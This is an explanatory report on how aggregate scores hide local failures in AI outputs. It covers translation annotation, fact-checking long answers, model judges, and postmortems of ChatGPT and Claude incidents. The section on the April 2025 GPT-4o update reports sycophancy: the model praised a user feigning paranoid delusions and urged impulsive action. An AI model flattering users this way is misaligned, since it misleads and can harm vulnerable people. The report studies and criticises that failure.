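The researchers compared the methods on 13 sets of English–German translations. A typical segment took 34 seconds with ESA and 49 seconds with MQM. The MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so ESA cost roughly a third as much per segment. Both methods ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation. ESA therefore seems good enough for ranking systems, at least in this language pair.

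According to *In the Blind* (2026), WMT's 2026 evaluation produced 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems, but none were labeled by type. Anyone looking for a particular fault, such as a wrong number, would have to classify the errors afterwards.

### Disagreement and missed errors

Annotators often disagree about what to mark. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work two months later, only 29.3% of the errors overlapped with ones the same person had marked before. An earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations, with different annotators and software, had found 3.37 errors per segment, while the new one found 0.53.

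If a strict annotator marks twice as many errors in every system, the ranking stays the same. For this reason, each annotator in Freitag and colleagues' study rated all ten systems on the same documents. People also agree more about serious errors. When Kocmi and colleagues compared two groups using ESA, the groups agreed that a segment contained an error 66.6% of the time, but 84.8% of the time for major errors. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that MQM annotators agree with one another significantly better than people who give only a score, so disagreement is not a reason to go back to single scores.

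Missed errors are a more serious objection, because a consistent ranking does not help if nobody has marked a wrong dose. To check whether annotators were paying attention, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, so that one sentence ended in "squirrels tense". ESA annotators marked only 56% of these planted errors and MQM annotators marked 76%, even though random words are much easier to see than a wrong digit.

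Kocmi and colleagues reply that ESA annotators can lower the overall score without marking the error, and the annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time. This is a good defence of ESA for ranking systems but not for finding local failures, because a lower score does not show where the error is.

More annotators would catch more errors. If each independently found 56% of errors, two would find 81% between them and three would find 91%. The real gain is probably smaller, because an error that one person overlooks is often hard for others to see too.

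The choice of annotators also matters. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators annotate translations that WMT's ESA annotators had already marked. The professionals found 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, but WMT's annotators had found only 21% of the errors the professionals found. Another group using ESA found 52% of them, so much of the shortfall came from something other than the method. Some of the professionals' additional marks may be matters of taste, but probably not most of them.

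Showing several translations of the same text together can save annotators time. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contrastive ESA* with professional translators on English–Japanese. With three translations on screen instead of one, the time per segment fell from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds, and the average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points out of 100.

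Annotators marked fewer errors per segment with three translations on the screen (1.5) than with one (1.9), even though one argument for this format is that spotting an error in one translation helps people notice it in another. Some of the time saved may therefore come from less thorough marking. In a smaller test, Zouhar and colleagues kept one translation on the screen but improved the instructions and interface. This result is more promising for finding local failures, because annotators marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8, though they took 11% longer.

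### How well software finds the same errors

WMT's 2025 evaluation tested whether software could mark errors at the same characters as a human annotator. It scored the software by F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's marks that match the person's) with recall (the share of the person's marks that the software finds). A mark in the right place with the wrong severity gets half credit. For most language pairs, a second person also marked the translations, which gives a realistic standard for the software's score.

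| English into | Best automatic F1 | Second annotator's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 10.1% | 12.0% |
| Chinese | 8.9% | 12.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| Ukrainian | 9.0% | 36.9% |
| Icelandic | 28.7% | 38.2% |
| Maasai | 35.4% | 93.4% |

GemSpanEval had the best average over all 16 language pairs, at 13.5%. Lavie and colleagues report the second annotators' average as 47.5%, although the plain mean of the 14 results they list is 40.0%. They conclude that current metrics "fail to localize errors".

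Both averages overstate how well people find small errors. Many of the Maasai translations were wrong from beginning to end, and some systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script for Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian. Two people can easily agree to mark the whole of such a segment. Without those four languages, the second annotators average 27% and GemSpanEval averages 10%. People are still clearly ahead, but in Japanese and Chinese they agree with each other hardly more than the best software agrees with them.

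A low F1 can also mean that the human marks are incomplete, because software loses points when it flags a real error that the first annotator missed. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, xCOMET and a prompted GPT-4o found 33% to 44% of the errors that the skilled translators had marked, while WMT's annotators had found 21%. This comparison does not count false alarms, so it does not show that the software was better overall, but it does suggest using software to propose errors for a person to confirm.

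WMT (2026) has since added an easier task, in which software only has to identify segments with no errors. If it could do this reliably, people could spend their time on the remaining segments.

Missed translation errors can also distort evaluations of language models. Developers often test models in other languages by translating English questions. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that models were less accurate on questions with translation errors, even after accounting for faults in the English originals and whether the model had answered the English version correctly. A wrong number in a translated question can therefore make a model seem worse at a language than it is.

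### Marking faulty regions in images

People can mark images in much the same way. For *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), annotators examined 18,000 generated images and marked regions that looked implausible or did not match the prompt. They also marked the words in the prompt that the image misrepresented or left out. They would mark a hand with six fingers, for example, or the word "dog" in the prompt if the image had no dog.

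The researchers then trained a model to predict these marks for new images. It learned from faults that people had noticed, whereas the network behind Zhu and colleagues' error maps learned to spot pasted patches.

The predicted marks have practical uses that a single score for the whole image does not. The researchers turned them into masks so that an image generator could redraw only the faulty regions. They also used the predictions to select better training images, and the improvements carried over to Muse, a generator whose images people had not marked. But the model learned from people's marks, so it may also have learned to miss the kinds of fault they tended to miss.

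## Long answers with one false claim

Software can check a long answer one claim at a time. If a chatbot writes a biography containing 30 facts and gets one year wrong, a program that looks up each fact separately could find the mistake. Researchers have built several such programs since 2023, and they are among the most developed methods for checking individual outputs.

### Splitting an answer into claims

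Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set out the procedure that later checkers generally follow:

1. Ask the model for a long text, such as a biography.
2. Split the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" becomes one claim about the city and another about the year.
3. Check each claim against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia.
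4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

The sentence about Curie scores 50% because it correctly says she was born in Warsaw but gets the year wrong. She was born in 1867. A model's FActScore is the average score across all its texts, excluding requests it declined.

This score measures precision but not recall, which is how much of the relevant information the model included, so three safe sentences can outscore a detailed page. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the method's assumptions: nobody can dispute whether the source supports a claim, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim is equally important. Under the last assumption, a wrong middle name lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction.

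### Searching for evidence

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced LongFact, a set of questions that need long answers, and SAFE, a checker that searches Google instead of a fixed source. SAFE uses a language model to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, check whether it is relevant, write up to five search queries, and give a verdict based on the results. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 model and search calls per claim.

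LongFact's metric, F1@K, also includes recall. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with K supported claims counting as full recall. With K set to 64, an answer with 30 true claims and no false ones has a recall of 47% and scores 64%. An answer with 64 true claims and six false ones scores 96%.

This makes sense for measuring how much correct information a model provides, but it makes a false claim even harder to see in the score. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in the LongFact results, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5, while GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, 95.0. The prompts also encourage length by asking for as many details and examples as possible, as *FactAlign* (2024) explains.

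### How many unsupported claims get through

Zheng and colleagues compared their checker, EAVer, with five earlier ones. EAVer groups related claims, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses what it finds. They trained it on 1,447 worked examples from Claude Opus 4.8, which had access to the correct labels. The table shows results on FaStFact-Bench, a test set with human-labelled claims. The search counts are averages over FaStFact-Bench and another test set.

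| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed as supported |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 35.9% |

Even the best checker passed more than a third of the unsupported claims. The rates cover only claims that a checker extracted in roughly the same words as the annotators, so they do not include errors lost when the checker split the answer into claims. More searching did not reliably help. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 42.1% of the unsupported claims without searching, a smaller share than four of the five older checkers, which ran on GPT-4.1.

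EAVer was less accurate on claims it had marked medium confidence (67.3%) than on those it had marked low confidence (80.4%). Zheng and colleagues give the example of a claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a search finds pages with both years. Obscure names and technical terms tend to produce narrower searches with clearer evidence.

### From 98% true claims to 45% flawed answers

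Suppose an answer contains 30 claims, each with an independent 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so about 45% of such answers contain at least one false claim. Yet the average share of true claims is still 98%. Even if a checker examines every claim separately, averaging its verdicts hides the errors.

If errors were independent, each claim in a 30-claim answer would need a 99.83% chance of being true for 95% of such answers to contain no errors. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that between 0.7% and 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on LongFact and FActScore prompts when it could browse the web. At those rates, and under the same assumption, between 19% and 26% of 30-claim answers would contain an error.

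The checker's mistakes also affect this estimate. If it missed 36% of false claims and raised no false alarms, it would find an error in only 32% of the answers in the 98% example, instead of 45%.

Errors are often not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name may get half a biography wrong. At an error rate of 2%, 100 answers of 30 claims each contain 60 false claims, and average accuracy is 98% however those claims are distributed. But 40 answers have no errors if each false claim is in a different answer, while 98 have no errors if all 60 are in two answers.

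Developers can instead report the share of answers with no errors, or add up errors weighted by severity. The table compares three invented models that each write 100 answers of 30 claims. A minor error counts as 1 point and a major one as 5, as in the scheme for marking translations.

| Model | False claims | True claims | Flawless answers | Penalty per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 minor, in 60 answers | 98% | 40% | 0.6 |
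| B | 30 major, in 30 answers | 99% | 70% | 1.5 |
| C | 90 minor, in 9 answers | 97% | 91% | 0.9 |

Each measure produces a different winner. The share of flawless answers is the most useful for someone who will rely on an answer without checking it, but it favours short answers and counts a trivial slip the same as a dangerous one. Weighting errors by severity corrects the second problem, though someone has to choose the weights. For legal or medical answers, it is reasonable to report the share with at least one major error.

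In August 2025, OpenAI published the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with a major error for four models, using real ChatGPT traffic. Its o3 model had slightly fewer wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its answers contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). These gaps are too small to say which model was better. For gpt-5-thinking, 4.5% of claims were wrong and 4.8% of answers had a major error. Its answers averaged about 7.5 claims, so if errors were independent, about 29% of answers would have contained at least one. Most of its false claims must therefore have been minor or clustered in a few answers, but the two percentages are not enough to tell which.

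In its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported both the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim, using a model with web access to find the errors. The news site Aigazine gives the results for GPT-5.2 Thinking as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of answers. In *Introducing GPT-5.2*, OpenAI explains that error rates are much lower for claims than for answers because most answers contain many claims, and warns that the checking models also make mistakes.

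### When error counts and mean scores disagree

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, August 2026) shows how the choice of measure can change a ranking of real models. It tested four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. In one question, a brother uses a phrase that literally means "blue the grocery", and the model has to explain that he wants someone to dash to the shop and come back.

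Native speakers broke each correct answer into criteria worth a set number of points. Human scorers gave points for each criterion a response met and deducted penalties for errors it introduced. A response's score was

100 × (points earned − penalties) / points available,

so a misleading answer could score below zero.

| Model | Mean score | Total points earned, as share of available | Errors | Worst response |
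|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 52.9% | 114 | −21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 54.3% | 103 | −44.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 51.5% | 117 | −6.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 43.0% | 132 | −24.2% |

Kimi K3 had the best mean, GPT-5.6 made the fewest errors, and Gemini 3.7's worst response was less bad than any other model's. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues write that the ranking is the same whether or not questions are weighted by their points, but their figures put GPT-5.6 ahead of Kimi K3 in the weighted average. With only 31 questions and such variable scores, the half-point gap between the two models' means could easily be chance. The study gives stronger evidence that these measures can disagree than that any of the top three models is best.

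The error counts also combine very different faults. GPT-5.6 had 17 formatting errors and 6 fabrications, while Gemini 3.7 had 2 and 18. More than a third of all errors were "ambiguous framing", such as the wrong level of formality. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues acknowledge that this category depends heavily on the scorer's judgement and that they still need to measure how well scorers agree.

### Planting one error in a good report

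Looking up claims does not catch faults such as missing evidence or poor reasoning. Developers often check for these with a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge may give one overall score or score each criterion in a rubric separately.

In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges notice a single fault in a long research report. They used a language model to introduce a particular fault, such as omitted evidence, into one passage and left the rest unchanged. Two annotators confirmed that the altered version had the fault and the original did not. Each judge then scored the two versions separately and succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score.

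| Judge | One overall score | Rubric, whole report | Rubric, passage by passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 14.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.5% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.0% | 38.0% | 55.3% |

When giving one overall score, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original answer in only one in eight pairs. Scoring each passage separately and using a rubric both mattered for the two strongest judges. Scoring by passage without a rubric raised the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the original to only 23.2% for Gemini and 34.8% for GPT-5.4.

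Some of the improvement may come from fewer ties, which count as failures. A judge that scores in whole numbers will often give both versions the same score. Averaging several criteria produces finer scores and so fewer ties, and a judge that scored at random without tying would succeed half the time. The results are therefore strong evidence that a single score usually misses a local fault, but weaker evidence that judges detect more than half of the faults when they apply a rubric to each passage. The judges are models from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

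Reading the whole report worked better for some faults, such as drifting from the question, because each passage can look fine by itself. A developer who wants to catch these faults as well as localized ones would need to judge both the whole report and each passage.

### Judges that misapply the criteria

A judge can find an error and still give a good score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared how model judges and experts grade students' mathematics. In two of its example cases, the judge named the student's key error but still gave too many points. Saving the judge's comments as well as its scores would at least let a developer find such errors.

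Judges also make mistakes on single criteria. In *RubricEval* (2026), GPT-4o was right on only 67.0% of criteria about form and 61.3% of those about order. Ordinary code could check many of these more reliably. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required a programmer to combine similar software tests. GPT-5.4 passed the whole answer because some tests met the criterion, overlooking others that did not. A criterion that covers many parts of an output can hide a local failure, as an overall score does.

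*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether judges respond to what a criterion means by reversing the criterion for medical conversations and leaving the answer unchanged. The judge changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by the model Gemma and 32.2% for those written by LLaMA. The paper argues that the verdict should always have changed. That is too strict if an answer can fail both versions, for example by recommending neither rest nor exercise, but such answers are unlikely to explain rates this low.

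### False alarms

Longer rubrics can reject more good outputs. If an output must pass every check, false alarms accumulate in the same way as false claims. With 12 independent checks that each wrongly fail a good report 10% of the time, only 28% of good reports would pass.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared six hand-written checks with up to 12 that a model had generated. The hand-written checks caught every flaw and passed 95.8% of correct reports, while the generated checks passed between 0% and 4.2% across several judges. Most of the false alarms came from checks that required something the report was never supposed to contain, such as advice to disable anonymous access.

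Presenting the hand-written checks as a single paragraph instead of a list made almost no difference. Their content mattered much more than their format, so itemised criteria help only if they cover the right things.

False alarms also occur when a judge compares an answer with a reference. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recommend car repairs from warranty claims. GPT-4o-mini compared the model's recommendations with the recorded repairs in 1,500 cases and scored 81 below 0.8 out of 1. Mo and colleagues then read those 81.

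| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| Same meaning in different words | 19 |
| Right repair, more or less detail | 16 |
| A repair left out | 17 |
| Right part, wrong repair | 6 |
| Wrong part | 23 |

In one of the 19 cases with the same meaning, the model wrote "replace tire" and the record also included the reason for the replacement. The 16 cases that differ in detail are harder to classify. For example, "sunroof assembly" instead of "panoramic roof track and shade assembly" identifies the right repair but could lead to the wrong cost estimate. Between 23% and 43% of the low scores were false alarms, depending on how many of those 16 cases are counted as false alarms.

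A developer who reads only the low-scored cases will not find the errors that the judge missed. There were probably many, because the judge scored 94.6% of the 1,500 cases at 0.8 or higher, while people scored only 81.5% of a separately reported set of 200 that high. The developer should also read a random sample of the outputs that passed.

### Answers that never arrived

An accuracy score can combine different failures even when answers are short and simply right or wrong. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, gave 150 competition problems from MATH to three Qwen models and two DeepSeek models, limiting each output to 2,048 tokens. Of the 450 Qwen outputs, 49 reached the limit without a final answer, compared with five of the 300 DeepSeek outputs.

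An accuracy score counts an unfinished solution as wrong. The automatic scorer marked 77 Qwen outputs as not correct, and nearly two thirds of these were unfinished solutions. Raising the token limit may be enough to fix those, but it would not help a model that finished with the wrong answer. When Yang and Hou raised DeepSeek's limit to 8,192 tokens, all five unfinished solutions reached an answer, and three were correct.

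Accuracy also treats declining to answer as an error. In *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy. But o4-mini answered 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%.

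Scoring can also change which model looks better. Yang and Hou's automatic scorer put Qwen 7.9 percentage points ahead of DeepSeek on MATH. They then had three model judges recheck 164 answers that the scorer might have wrongly rejected, including some produced under the higher limit. All three accepted 118 as correct. When Yang and Hou counted only unanimous decisions, DeepSeek led by 6.9 points at the 2,048-token limit.

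That reversal does not prove that DeepSeek was better, because the judges rechecked 70 of its 75 rejected answers but only 24 of Qwen's 77. All but four of the other 53 Qwen outputs lacked a final answer to recheck, and the researchers no longer had the full Qwen responses.

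## Faults in ChatGPT and Claude that users noticed first

Chatbot users sometimes notice faults that the developer's tests missed. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three such incidents. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's ChatGPT flatter its users. In August and September 2025, three bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. In March and April 2026, three changes had a similar effect on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

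### Flattery that did well in an A/B test

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes a more worrying case, in which a user pretended to have paranoid delusions and the model praised the user's clarity and self-trust.

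This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users against their interest. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The likely cause was a change in training. OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and the update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

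OpenAI had tested the update with offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of questions covering subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as the model's personality. OpenAI's safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm that a malicious user could cause. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, a step known as a vibe check. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave some users the new version and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns with those of users who still had the old version.

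The offline evaluations generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back daily. The only warning came from some expert testers, who felt the model was slightly off.

Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI writes that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test result. In either case, OpenAI chose to rely on its metrics and launch the model.

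This failure was a coverage gap, because OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery. Dilution does not explain it, since the flattery was a broad shift in tone, and a fault that affects a large share of answers will move an average if a test measures it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned that research into a check on new versions. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

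The A/B test probably registered the flattery as an improvement, because people often like praise. A larger test would only have measured users' preference more precisely. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for both training and testing, the kind of overlap that Lavie and colleagues advise against in translation.

An A/B test is good evidence of how people react to a new version in the short term, but much weaker evidence of whether its advice is good for them, which they may not find out for months, if ever. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement after the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

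By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI saw that the update was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results look good, and that it will give some updates to volunteers first. It also added tests for sycophancy. On one of these, where lower scores are better, the next default model scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

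### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

Claude's users began reporting worse answers in early August 2025. The reports became more frequent, and in late August Anthropic began investigating and found three separate bugs. The company explained them on September 17 in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025).

| Fault | Models | Dates | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
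| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and broken code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | No figure published |
| The most probable word went missing | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 | August 26 to September 12 | No figure published |

These bugs were all in the software that runs the models for customers, not in the trained models. Anthropic has to adapt this software to three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google.

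The stray characters show how such software can make a model write something it would almost never write otherwise. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The server converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. It then picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

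Suppose the obvious next word in an English answer has a score of 12 and a Thai greeting has a score of −2. The English word is then e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, times as likely. If a faulty calculation adds 14 to the greeting's score, the two become equally likely. Because the scores are exponents, a moderate error in one has an enormous effect on the probability.

Claude's servers also filter out unlikely tokens, keeping only the most probable ones, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. This would normally remove the Thai greeting, but not if the filter receives the corrupted probabilities. The numbers here are invented. Anthropic attributes the real error to an optimisation meant to make its Google chips run faster, but does not give the exact calculation that went wrong.

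OpenAI had a similar failure in February 2024, when ChatGPT began producing nonsensical sequences of words. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes the failure to low-level code that returned wrong results on certain GPU configurations, causing the model to choose slightly wrong numbers, which corresponded to the wrong words.

Claude's missing-word bug could also make an unlikely token much more likely. Suppose a model gives the correct digit in a date a probability of 97% and one of the wrong digits 0.5%. If the server loses the correct digit, the remaining probabilities add up to 3%. Rescaling them to 100% raises the wrong digit from 0.5% to about 17%.

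Anthropic's engineers had noticed a similar problem in December 2024, when the software for Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. Parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision, so they could rank different tokens first. The engineers installed a workaround, then removed it on August 26, 2025, when they deployed what they believed was a proper fix. The workaround had been hiding another bug. To save time, the servers used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but a fault in Google's compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could make the results completely wrong.

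This happened only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together. It also depended on what the chip calculated just before or after and whether debugging tools were running, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

### Why the evaluations did not react

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also try the model themselves and release changes to a small group first. The evaluations did not pick up the decline users were describing. Anthropic writes that this was partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes".

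After producing one Thai word in an English paragraph, a model usually returns to English because it generates each token based on all the text so far, and nearly all of that text is English. A benchmark that checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem would give such a response full marks, although any reader would see the fault.

The tests therefore missed the unexpected characters mainly because they didn't check for them, which is easy to fix. A short script can search English answers for Thai letters, and Anthropic has added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. The broken code is harder to catch this way, because a test has to run or at least parse it.

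The routing bug was harder to detect with any average. Suppose a benchmark sends its questions through the same system as customers' requests, and the wrong servers cut accuracy from 80% to 40%. The score would fall by 6.4 percentage points if 16% of requests were misrouted, but by only 0.32 points if 0.8% were, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the benchmark bypassed the faulty routing, the score would not fall. Anthropic now runs quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. These should catch a fault as common as this one was on August 31, but could still miss one as rare as it was when it began on August 5.

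The share of requests also understates how many people had a problem. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The actual risk was more uneven, because the share of misrouted requests rose sharply on August 29 and the routing was "sticky", so after one message reached a wrong server, the next ones usually did too. Some people therefore got poor answers for whole conversations while others saw nothing wrong.

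The platform customers used to reach Claude made an even bigger difference. The bug peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected less than 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

Some outside engineers thought Anthropic had drawn the wrong lesson. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests and observed that Anthropic planned to rely even more on evaluations. A unit test checks a small piece of code by itself, for example by comparing the approximate method's results with an exact sort's.

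The criticism is reasonable, because a unit test doesn't depend on whether the model recovers later in the answer. But a simple test could have missed this bug, which appeared intermittently depending on what else the chip was doing. Anthropic removed the risk more directly by switching to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Six months later, Claude Code's users complained again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces their complaints to three changes that affected different groups of users at different times. Claude's API was unaffected, so anyone running a benchmark through it would have found nothing wrong.

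On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before acting, from high to medium, because at high it sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium had been slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so the tests did detect the loss, and Anthropic decided it was worth accepting. Users disagreed, and Anthropic first made the setting easier to find. Most people kept the default, so Anthropic changed it back to high on April 7.

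This first change is a problem of judgement more than of detection. The "slightly lower" result was an average over many tasks, and programmers may care most about the hard ones, where extra reasoning probably helps most. Anthropic has not published a breakdown that would show whether the drop was larger on those tasks.

The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. To make old sessions cheaper to resume, Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once if a session had been idle for more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it again on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

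The bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. A test that starts a new session and finishes within minutes can never trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, one of them by suppressing it in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

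Long-idle sessions were routine for some of Anthropic's customers, though the company calls them a corner case. In the blog post *24th April 2026*, Willison (2026), a programmer, describes often leaving sessions for an hour, a day or longer, and counted 11 open at the time of writing. An average over all sessions would give little weight to the bug in these sessions, yet people who work this way could run into it every day.

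Anthropic made the third change on April 16, when it released Claude Opus 4.7, which tends to write a lot. It added an instruction to the system prompt that limited text between actions, such as running a command, to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

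A 3% drop on one evaluation is not strong evidence by itself. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or say how much its results vary between runs, and anyone who runs enough evaluations will eventually find one that falls by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Deleting one instruction has little downside, so withdrawing it was sensible even if the evidence was weak.

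The original tests missed the drop because they did not include the evaluation that showed it. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to test the effect of individual lines. It has also promised slower rollouts for changes that might make the model less capable, and more of its staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public. That last measure is the most relevant to the idle-session bug, because staff who leave sessions open overnight would then encounter the same faults as customers.

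### User reports as a detector

User reports led to the discovery of the faults in all three incidents, but the delay varied a lot.

| Fault | Days from release to first fix or rollback |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT: flattery | 4 |
| Claude: wrong servers | 30 |
| Claude: stray characters | 8 |
| Claude: missing word, Haiku 3.5 | 9 |
| Claude: missing word, Opus 3 | 17 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning | 34 |
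| Claude Code: idle sessions | 15 |
| Claude Code: length limit | 4 |

Everyone who used the default model was exposed to the flattery, and a single screenshot could demonstrate it. The wrong-server bug at first affected fewer than 1% of requests and had no distinctive symptom. The length limit was also short-lived, but by then Anthropic was already investigating Claude Code because of earlier complaints.

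Anthropic writes that in both Claude incidents it could not at first tell the reports from normal variation in feedback. A complaint count is an aggregate metric, so it dilutes a rare failure just as a benchmark score does. Suppose 1% of ordinary requests and 10% of misrouted ones lead to a complaint. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall complaint rate rises from 1% to only 1.07%. If 16% are misrouted, it rises to 2.44%.

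Complaints surged on August 29, 2025, when the routing bug spread, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with a seemingly routine change it had made that day to how it distributed requests.

Individual reports can be much more useful than a count of complaints. In *Model output quality* (2025), its status page for the 2025 incident, Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs. After finding the missing-word bug in Haiku 3.5, the company noticed that complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same pattern, and on September 12 it reversed the change in that model too. But its privacy rules limit engineers' access to conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not examine many of the bad answers.

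Grouping outputs by where they came from can also reveal a fault that an average hides. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models kept mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors, without an obvious fall in any evaluation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which were therefore almost 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. A faulty reward signal in that personality's training had favoured creature metaphors, and the habit had spread from there.

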